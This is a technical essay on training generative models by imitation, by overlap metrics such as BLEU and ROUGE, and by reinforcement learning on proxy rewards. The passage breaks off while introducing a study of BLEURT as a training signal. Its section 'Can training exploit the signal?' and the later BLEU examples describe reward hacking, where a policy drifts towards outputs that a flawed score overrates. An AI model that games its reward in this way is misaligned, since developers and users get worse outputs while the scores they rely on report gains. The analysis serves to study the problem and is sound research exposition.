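# Training generative models by imitation, by comparison with references, and by reinforcement learning on proxy rewards

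## Three ways to tell a generative model what a good output is

A generative model is a computer program, almost always a neural network, that produces text, images, music or other material in response to a request, called the prompt. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce. Researchers call this distribution the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that prompt x leads to output y.

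Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good essay or a good picture, so developers need another way to indicate which outputs should become more likely. They can give the model examples to copy, compare its outputs with such examples, or score its outputs.

A *reference* is an example output that counts as good, written by a person or a stronger model. *Imitation training* raises the probability that the policy gives to references. For language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define its objective as maximising the average of log π(y | x) over a collection of prompts x and references y. The cross-entropy loss is the negative of this average. The model generates no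 outputs of its own during this training.

Unlike imitation, comparison requires the model to produce an output, which a formula then scores by how closely it resembles the reference. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, count shared words and phrases. The strictest comparison gives one point for an exact match and zero otherwise, which suits arithmetic better than poetry because an arithmetic problem usually has only one correct answer.

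A score can also be computed without references. It may come from a reward model, a network that has learned from human or AI judgements to rate outputs, or from a hand-made rule, such as a check that the lettering in an image is legible. Such a score, r(x, y), is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for quality, which no program can compute directly. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to raise either a comparison score or a proxy reward. The model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), part of the difference from imitation is that imitation corrects the model token by token towards one particular response, while reinforcement learning from human judgements works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from poor ones.

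### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. People give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and both are good. Nobody gives C, which is bad. A flawed proxy reward scores A and B at 0.7 each and C at 0.9.

Imitation maximises 0.6 log π(A) + 0.4 log π(B). The maximum is at the proportions in the data, 60/40/0. Any probability on C leaves less for A and B, which lowers the objective. If a policy dropped B altogether, the objective would be minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

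When the model is scored by comparison with references, a program draws one person at random, takes that person's answer as the reference, and gives the model a point if its answer matches. The average score is 0.6 π(A) + 0.4 π(B). A policy that reproduces the human mix earns 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. Similarly, someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best to bet on heads every time. With the proxy reward, always answering C earns 0.9, far more than any other answer.

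| Goal of training | A | B | C | Average exact match | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the references | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Match a randomly drawn reference | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Maximise the proxy reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Imitation and matching use the same human answers but produce different policies. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the difference to a logarithm. If p is the probability that the policy produces the correct answer, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, while likelihood training (imitation) maximises the average of log p. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so likelihood training pushes much harder on answers the policy seldom gives. The paper expands log p into a series whose first term alone gives ordinary reinforcement learning. It assumes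 one correct answer per prompt, but the same calculation works for a reference drawn at random. With one term, the best policy for the three answers is 100/0/0; with two, it is 80/20/0; with three, about 68/32/0; and as more terms are added, it approaches 60/40/0.

Jiang and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of reinforcement learning. Imitation is equivalent to reinforcement learning where the reward for an exact match is 1 divided by the probability the policy already gave that output. If the policy gives A 60% and B 40%, a match on B gets a reward of 2.5 and a match on A gets 1.67. Since A appears as the reference 1.5 times as often as B, the two effects balance and the policy does not change.

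### Can training exploit the signal?

Suppose A and B have a true value of 1 and C has a true value of 0. A policy that switches from the human mix to always answering C raises its average proxy reward from 0.7 to 0.9, while its true quality falls from 1 to 0. This is an example of *reward gaming*, which many papers call reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises but true quality stays the same or falls. Neither copying nor exact matching can lead to C, because none of the references is C.

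*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. In one example, a robot cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. The robot in this example follows a fixed plan. The paper proves that when policies can choose actions at random, as generative models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. Hardly any useful proxy will meet this condition. But the definition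 counts every harmful change of policy, whether or not training would ever make it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as conservative.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's outputs, and hacking occurs when optimising that score leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In a driving example, the base policy is ordinary human driving. In the three-answer case, answering C every time earns less true reward than the human mix of answers, which serves as the base policy. The case is too small for a correlation, though, because the proxy scores every answer that people give at 0.7. A developer who tested the proxy only on those answers would find no fault in it.

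Researchers commonly track how far training has carried a policy with *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which comes first. *Forward KL* averages over the data, with the human answers as P and the policy as Q. *Reverse KL* swaps them and averages over the policy's own outputs. For the policy that always answers A, the forward KL is infinite because people answer B 40% of the time and the policy never does. Its reverse KL is only 0.51, the natural logarithm of 1/0.6. The reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy sometimes gives an answer that no human gives, such as C.

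Lambert shows that imitation minimises forward KL from the data to the policy. In most reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers also subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is β times the reverse KL between the policy and the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Papers often call the base model the reference model, but it is unrelated to reference outputs. The best policy under the penalty is the base model's distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled to sum to one.

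A perfect imitator would give C zero probability, and reinforcement learning would leave it at zero because it only multiplies the base model's probabilities. But real networks give almost every output a little probability. If the base model starts at 59.4% A, 39.6% B and 1% C, the best policy produces C about 7% of the time with β = 0.1, about 36% with β = 0.05, and more than 99% with β = 0.02. The proxy has the same fault in each case, and β only changes how much that fault affects the output.

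### How much variety survives?

The policy that always answers A gives good answers, but a user who wants B will never get it, however often they ask. *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, shows this. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Let the correct answer again be that of a randomly drawn person. The human mix then scores 0.52 with one sample, 0.76 with two and 0.96 with five, while the always-A policy stays at 0.60.

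Another difficulty is that the proxy reward gives A and B the same score. If a filter removed C, every split between A and B would earn 0.7, so the objective would give no reason to prefer one split to another, and the result would depend on how training proceeds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes. Under exact gradient ascent, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. While the model still produces worse answers, A and B are both above average, and the more common one gains faster.

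They conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable even with equal rewards, which is a stronger claim than their formula supports. If A and B are the only answers left, both advantages are exactly zero and the ratio stays the same, so any further drift must come from sampling noise. A KL penalty also works against collapse, because the best policy under it multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor and so keeps them at 60 to 40. Still, the pressure towards the more common answer seems real, and a small experiment in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) supports this. A learner that initially favoured a few actions had to choose among 50, two of them correct. Likelihood training tended to raise the probability of the less likely correct action, and could make the two equally probable after ten iterations. With REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm,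 penalties for wrong actions tended to raise the probability of whichever action was already the most probable, right or wrong.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With exact matching, where the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, this restores the human mix of 60/40/0. With the flawed proxy, it gives roughly 30/30/39, so the policy again produces all three answers but produces the bad one most often. A method can therefore restore variety without fixing reward gaming.

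### How good can the outputs become?

Now suppose that B is slightly worse than A, with a true value of 0.8 against 1. The perfect imitator averages 0.92, the same as the people it copied. Exact matching scores 1 because it settles on the majority answer, which here is the better one. If the two values were swapped, imitation would average 0.88 and exact matching would score 0.8. A method's *quality ceiling* is the best quality it can reach with its data and its signal. For imitation, at least in this small example, the ceiling is the average quality of the references.

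Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than anything people write. Imitation gives D no probability, and a reward for exactly matching a human answer never rewards it. A proxy score can reward D because it applies to outputs that nobody has written. For the policy to learn D, the proxy must score D higher than C, and the policy must sometimes produce D during training, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model samples. The policy can reach D because it is not limited to human answers, but this also exposes it to C. Most of the disagreement about these methods is over how often real proxies lead to an answer like D rather than one like C, which is an empirical question.

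### The usual order of training

Most developers of language models can use more than one signal. Jiang and colleagues find that they usually train by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. The stage before both, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a vast stock of text, is also imitation, and Lambert notes that it has the same loss function as supervised fine-tuning. Imitation comes first because a network with random weights would almost never produce an answer worth reinforcing. Once it has copied many good answers, it produces them often enough for a score to distinguish them from worse ones.

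Lambert traces how the recipe has grown. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method became the template for ChatGPT, first learned to imitate roughly 10,000 examples. A reward model then learned from comparisons of outputs on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning against that reward model used another 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, learned from about a million examples to imitate and about a million pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

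DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. It first imitated more than 100,000 worked solutions, which came from an earlier model that had itself learned by reinforcement. It then went through a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, imitated about 800,000 samples, many of them the best outputs of that stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Imitation still came first, but the references in this kind of training are no longer human answers in the sense of the 60/40 example.

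By 2026 several developers had moved to a branching version. They start with a shared round of imitation, then train separate specialists, each with further imitation and heavy reinforcement learning. Finally, they train a single student model on its own outputs, with the specialists as teachers. Lambert lists nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about this approach.

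Other designs mix the signals within one stage. Jiang and colleagues survey several of these. One has the model copy the opening of a reference answer and applies reinforcement learning to the continuation that it writes itself. Another trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. A third uses reinforcement learning while the model's success rate during training is above a set threshold and returns to imitation when the rate drops below it. Developers therefore mostly choose how much of each signal to use, and in what form.

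## Imitation: training on example outputs

A reference for a language model is a sequence of tokens, y₁ to y_T. Taking logarithms turns the product of their probabilities into a sum, in which each term depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, called the prefix:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative of this sum, averaged over the references. A true next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, and nothing if it is 1.

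He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, derive the link between this loss and forward KL in a few lines. Let P be the distribution that the references come from. Leaving out the prompt, the average loss splits into two parts:

−E[log π(y)] = −E[log P(y)] + E[log (P(y) / π(y))]

Both averages run over references drawn from P. The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the references are. Training can't change it, so even a perfect imitator has a loss above zero. The second part is the forward KL, KL(P ‖ π). For the 60/40 mix of answers A and B, the entropy is 0.67, which is also the loss of a policy that copies the mix. A 90/10 policy has a loss of 0.98, and the difference of 0.31 is its forward KL.

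Developers never have P, only a finite sample from it. A network that memorised its references could reach a low loss without coming any closer to P, so developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training. They often report it as *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A language model that He and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles reached a perplexity of 24, which means that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words.

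### One training step

Suppose the prompt is to translate "chat noir" into English and the reference is "black cat". The program feeds the network the prompt and the first word of the reference, "black". For the second word, the network assigns a probability of 50% to "dog", 30% to "bird" and 20% to "cat".

The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token, by exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score equals the token's probability, minus one if the token is the true one. Lowering the loss therefore raises the score of "cat" in proportion to 0.8, and lowers the scores of "dog" and "bird" in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. If the scores moved by these amounts, the probability of "cat" would rise to 46%, while "dog" would fall to 31% and "bird" to 23%. In practice, each update is usually much smaller,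 and because it changes the network's weights, it also shifts the predictions for other prompts.

At the next position the program supplies "black cat" as the prefix, even though the model would probably have written "black dog". Always taking the prefix from the reference is called *teacher forcing*. It makes training fast because all the true prefixes are available from the start. A transformer, the usual network for language, can therefore predict every position in one pass, whereas generation has to go token by token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the dominance of this kind of training to its simplicity and ease of scaling.

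### The same idea for images

Diffusion and flow models, two common kinds of image generator, also learn by restoring a missing part of a reference. For text, the missing part is the next token. For an image, it is the detail that noise has hidden. In a simple flow model, training takes a reference image x₀, draws random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

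The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the clean image to the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true direction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction, computing a new prediction for each step. Diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions and often predict the noise alone.

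The connection with forward KL is looser here than for text. With one weighting of the noise levels, the squared errors add up to an upper bound on −log π(x₀), so reducing them reduces an upper bound on the cross-entropy. Developers often choose a different weighting because it produces better-looking pictures.

Squared error also makes the network predict averages. If the references are single-pixel images, half black (−1) and half white (+1), and the noisy value is 0.5 at t = 0.9, the best estimate of the clean pixel is 0.06, a grey that appears in none of the references. At t = 0.2, the same value almost certainly came from a white pixel, so the best estimate is practically 1. The grey estimate does no harm as long as later steps move the pixel to black or white. But a network too small to learn the sharp switch between the two can leave the pixel grey.

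### Where a limited model puts its probability

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving any reference a tiny probability, but it penalizes probability on bad outputs only indirectly. A model that cannot fit the data exactly therefore tends to spread its probability over all the references and the outputs between them.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers, half clustered around −3 and half around +3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest, at 1.1, for a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3. About 49% of this model's outputs fall between −2 and 2, where only 2% of the data lies. A narrow curve that fitted the right-hand cluster perfectly would produce only good outputs, but its forward KL would be about 35 because it would almost never produce outputs from the other cluster. Reverse KL is lower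 for the narrow curve than for the wide one, so minimising it fits the model to one cluster.

Text has gaps of this kind too. If half the references answer "New York" and half "Los Angeles", a model that chose each word independently would do best by giving each of these words a probability of one half. It would then write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. A language model avoids this mistake because it conditions the second word on the first. But it still gives a little probability to almost every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving each unsuitable token a probability of one in five million would add up to about a 1% chance of picking one at every step.

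A user can reduce this stray probability without retraining by sampling at a low *temperature*, T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches zero the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose the three answers are single tokens, and the model gives A 59.4%, B 39.6% and the bad answer C 1%. At T = 0.5, A gets 69%, B 31% and C only 0.02%. At T = 0.2, B falls to 12%. Once C has almost disappeared, lowering T further only reduces variety. Fine-tuning on a small set of references can also reduce variety, and Jiang and colleagues describe a variant of the loss meant to prevent this.

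Lowering the temperature helps only if the good outputs are the more probable ones. It makes the bell curve's outputs worse, because the curve peaks at 0, in the middle of the gap. Lowering T to 0.25 raises the share of outputs between −2 and 2 from 49% to 81%.

Language models can also lose quality as they lose variety. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, continue passages from Wikipedia, and scored how often sequences of four tokens recurred. Greedy decoding scored 0.90, compared with 0.19 for sampling at T = 1, 0.16 at T = 1.2 and 0.03 for human text. Greedy decoding used 7,833 different tokens in total, while sampling at T = 1 used 23,729. One greedy continuation kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Reducing variety therefore improves quality over only part of the temperature range,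 at least for a small model like this one.

### From true prefixes to the model's own

The model trains only on prefixes from references, but during generation it continues prefixes that it wrote itself, which may contain mistakes not found in the references. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. One bad token could lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it makes further mistakes.

Even without exposure bias, small error rates matter in long outputs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the simplifying assumptions that each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that nothing corrects a mistake. The chance that t steps are all correct is then p^t. With a 1% error rate per token, the chance that 200 tokens are all correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance falls to one half at a length of ln 0.5 / ln p. Reducing the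 error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this length from 69 tokens to 693, so a small improvement per token permits much longer outputs.

The 13% success rate applies to tasks in which any wrong token ruins the output, such as copying a key. An essay with an awkward word can still be acceptable. The 200 tokens contain two errors on average, and this number grows in proportion to length. Exposure bias would make the error rate rise after the first mistake.

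### How fast can the errors grow?

In the worst case, a model that makes one mistake gets every later token wrong. With the same 1% chance of a first mistake at each token, an average of about 114 of the 200 tokens would then be wrong, instead of two. The growth with length is easier to see at smaller error rates. At 0.1% per token, doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens nearly quadruples the average number of wrong tokens, from about 19 to about 70.

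Ross and Bagnell turned this reasoning into a general bound in 2010. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, the total extra error when the model writes its own prefixes lies between Tε and T²ε, where T is the length and ε is the average error per step when the prefixes come from an expert (the source of the references). At the lower end, errors do not accumulate. The upper end assumes only that a mistake can spoil every later step, and Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state problem in which the error does grow with the square of the length.

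One way to limit this growth is to let the model write and have an expert supply the right next step for each prefix it produces. The growth is then linear if mistakes are easy to recover from, but the expert has to stay available throughout training. Wulfmeier and colleagues apply another remedy, inverse reinforcement learning, to language models. It trains the model to choose each token based partly on how it affects later ones.

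Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that imitation can often avoid the quadratic growth without such help, provided it uses the logarithmic loss that language models already use. ("Behaviour cloning" is the name for imitation training in robotics.) The older analysis starts from the average number of mistakes per step. Foster and colleagues instead measure how far apart the expert and the model are in their probabilities for whole outputs, which is what the sum of log probabilities fits. For an expert that always makes the same choice after the same prefix, they prove that the model's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

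8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of references, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the output does not appear.

To see why, suppose the expert and the model write side by side from the same prompt. Their prefixes are identical until they first choose different tokens, so it doesn't matter whose prefix each of them sees up to that point. The chance that they differ anywhere in an output is therefore the same whether the expert or the model writes it. The model loses at most R if they differ and nothing otherwise. Log-loss training keeps the chance of any difference below a limit set by the number of references. An independent 1% error rate at every token would exceed that limit as outputs get longer, because the chance of at least one error reaches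 87% at 200 tokens. So under these assumptions, either the error rate per token must fall as outputs get longer, or the errors must be concentrated in a few outputs.

The first assumption is that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly. The second is that the network is no more complex for long outputs than for short ones. Foster and colleagues expect this when the same parameters serve every position, as they do in a transformer. The table gives their results as the growth in the number of references needed to keep the shortfall fixed. This growth also depends on how the reward is spread over the output and on whether the expert chooses at random.

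| Expert and network | One capped reward for the whole output | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Expert makes fixed choices; positions share parameters | No growth with length | Proportional to length |
| Expert makes fixed choices; each position has its own parameters | Proportional to length | Square of length |
| Expert makes random choices; positions share parameters | No growth with length | Square of length in the worst case |

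Human writing belongs in the last row, since different people continue the same prefix differently. Whether quadratic growth remains possible depends on how one scores the text. A single mark for an essay falls in the first column of results, and a count of wrong words in the second. Even in the second column, the growth is linear if no single choice changes the eventual reward by much. Foster and colleagues also prove that, when positions share parameters, letting the model consult the expert during training cannot improve on these rates without further assumptions.

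The assumption that the network can reproduce the expert is the hardest to accept for language, because no network reproduces human writers exactly. If the best available policy still makes mistakes at rate ε per step, the older method of minimising the number of mistakes can again lose an amount proportional to ε times the output's length. Log loss keeps its guarantee if the best policy is close to the expert by a stricter measure that compares whole outputs, but nobody has shown that language models meet that condition.

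Foster and colleagues' own experiments show how much depends on the assumptions. When they varied the length of a walking simulation and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall hardly grew. In their only language test, they trained a small transformer to close sequences of nested brackets by copying another transformer that had already learned the task. This time the shortfall did increase with length. They attribute the increase to longer sequences needing a more complex network, and a rough measure of complexity did rise with length. Longer documents may well need a more complex network too, since a long argument has more to keep track of than a short one.

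### Evidence from language models

He et al. tested exposure bias directly. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia either a true prefix or one the model had written, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the true prefix should help a lot, and help more as the prefix gets longer. The true prefix improved automatic scores by about 1% or less, and the gain did not increase meaningfully as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave the 20-word continuations 3.74 for quality after a true 20-word prefix and 3.72 after the model's own. Scores for consistency with the prefix differed by about 3%, with no clear upward trend as the prefix grew.

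The model also recovered from much worse prefixes. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a true prefix, the score for the words that followed dropped by 5% to 10%, but the gap shrank as the model wrote more. They acknowledge that the test has limits. A model that ignored its prefix would pass it, and 60 words is short.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with outputs of up to 512 tokens. They used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert, and measured how far the original GPT-2 departed from it on true prefixes and on prefixes the original model had generated. The accumulated error grew faster than length, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. But it exceeded linear growth by only 61% with greedy decoding, 39% when sampling at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 1.2. The quadratic limit is the linear one multiplied by the output's length,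 so for a few hundred tokens it would allow errors hundreds of times greater. An excess of 61% is real accumulation, but it is much closer to linear growth than to the quadratic limit.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues mostly sampled at T = 1 and generated short texts, while the largest errors in Arora and colleagues' study came from greedy and similar decoding in longer texts. Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on true prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token when the model generated its own prefixes. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that long outputs will stay coherent.

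In newer models, errors accumulate most clearly in tasks with a running state. Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15 when it answered without intermediate reasoning. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, including in larger models. Accuracy was also somewhat lower after a long history with no errors, so length contributes too.

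Sinha, Arun and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-token training, since a text full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes. If they are right, the model is imitating a careless writer. These models had also gone through further stages of training, so the experiment cannot show whether imitation alone caused the effect.

A mistake can also persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, he added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count was added before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. This is a small study of one model, but its result differs from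 the worst case behind the quadratic bound because the model kept adding one correctly from the wrong starting point.

By contrast, Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that wrong answers in the history did not reduce the accuracy of "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four additions in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. R1 had both additional reinforcement learning and room to work through the sum, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

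## Rewards that count overlap with a reference text

Exact matching gives a long answer no credit if it differs from the reference by a single word. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit. Researchers designed them to compare finished translation and summarisation systems, and later began to use them as training rewards. A metric's errors matter more in training, because the model will drift towards any output that the metric overrates.

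### How BLEU scores a sentence

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts n-grams, meaning sequences of n consecutive words:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The weights wₙ are usually equal and add up to one, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the shares. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" six times counts as one match if the reference contains "the" once. BP is a brevity penalty, without which a single short phrase copied from the reference could get a perfect score. It equals exp(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is no greater than the reference's length r, and 1 when the output is longer.

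BLEU can score an output that contradicts the reference higher than a correct paraphrase. With the reference "The drug did not reduce deaths", the output "The drug did reduce deaths" has the opposite meaning but scores 0.71 when BLEU counts sequences of up to two words. All five of the output's words occur in the reference, so the one-word precision p₁ is 1. Three of its four two-word sequences also occur there, all but "did reduce", so the two-word precision p₂ is 0.75. The geometric mean of the two is 0.87. The output has five words and the reference six, so this is multiplied by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 6/5) = 0.82, which gives 0.71. The correct paraphrase "The drug had no effect on mortality" scores 0.22 because it shares only "the", "drug" and "the drug" with the reference.

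BLEU normally counts sequences of up to four words. Both outputs would then score zero, because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Such zeros are rare when BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, as its designers intended. In training, each output needs its own score, so developers smooth the counts or change the formula.

BLEU allows more variation in wording when there are several references, because an n-gram counts if any of them contains it. If "The drug had no effect on mortality" is added as a second reference, the score for "The drug had no effect on deaths" rises from 0.27 to 0.91, while the score for the false statement stays at 0.71.

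ROUGE, which is used for summaries, mainly measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. The false statement contains three of the reference's five two-word sequences, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.6. CIDEr, which is used for image captions, compares an output with several human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare in the whole collection. BERTScore compares vectors that a neural network computes for each word in its context, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

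Partial credit can also reward bad outputs that exact matching would not. Suppose four people describe a blurred photograph as "blue car", "red van", "blue bus" and "grey van". If the reward is the share of matching single words, the highest-scoring output is "blue van", which nobody gave. It scores 0.5 against each description, while each human answer averages 0.375 across the four, including itself. Counting two-word sequences as well removes this advantage, because "blue van" matches none of them. Matching longer sequences therefore discourages blends, but it also lowers the scores of accurate paraphrases.

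### The first wave, 2015 to 2023

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to correct both exposure bias and a second mismatch, which is that imitation raises the probability of single words while researchers judge whole outputs by BLEU or ROUGE. REINFORCE addresses both because it scores whole sentences that the model has written itself. An update makes the words of a sentence more probable if the sentence scores above a baseline and less probable if it scores below. But Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from random weights, with about 10,000 words to choose from at every step.

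Their solution, MIXER, first trains the model by imitation. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and imitation for the rest, and moves the boundary back in stages until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 for news headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU for German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU for image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. Part of the improvement may have come from training on the model's own prefixes. Another method, which mixed the model's own words into the prefixes but kept the imitation loss, reached 20.1 BLEU in translation, though it did worse than plain imitation on headlines.

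The gains were also specific to the metric. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the headline model on ROUGE, its BLEU score was 5.8, compared with 8.2 after imitation and 9.3 after training on BLEU. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the output, and BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

Image captioning gave a clearer result. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced *self-critical* training in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The model produces one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, as it would in actual use. Training makes the sampled caption more probable if it has the higher CIDEr score, and less probable otherwise. The greedy caption serves as the baseline, so the method does not need a second network to estimate one. In one comparison,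 CIDEr, which can exceed 100, rose from 90.9 to 106.3, and BLEU, ROUGE and a fourth metric also rose. On the task's official evaluation server, the best CIDEr score rose from 104.9 to 114.7. Agreement among four metrics is better evidence than a gain on one, although all four compare the output with the same human captions. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still discusses self-critical training as the established approach, though one with limitations.

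The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes a summariser that scored higher on ROUGE after self-critical training than after imitation, but people found the resulting summaries hard to read. Training on a mixture of the two losses made the summaries more readable and kept ROUGE above the level reached with imitation alone.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translation model trained by imitation until it stopped improving, then by reinforcement learning with a small amount of imitation. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU counts all the sequences of one to four words that the output and the reference share, then divides by the total number of such sequences in whichever text has more. Like BLEU, it scores the false statement about the drug (0.50) higher than the correct paraphrase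 (0.14).

For English to French, this second stage raised the average BLEU score of single models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the sentences used to monitor training but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. The team then combined eight English–French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. The second stage had raised the combined models' BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but their human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82.

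The team gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not measure what people value. An older phrase-based system in the same test scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points below the imitation-trained models. As a rough estimate from that ratio, a further 0.81 BLEU points should add about 0.14 rating points, a difference that 500 sentences might fail to show. The test therefore cannot rule out a real improvement in quality, but it gave the team no evidence of one. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

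### Universal translations

An obvious remedy was a metric that compares meaning. BLEURT is a neural network that uses a reference to predict how a person would rate an output, and its scores agree with human ratings better than BLEU's do. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well such metrics work as training signals in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation models by imitation, then fine-tuned copies of them on one metric each. For this they used minimum risk training: they generated 12 candidate translations of each source sentence, scored them, and made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

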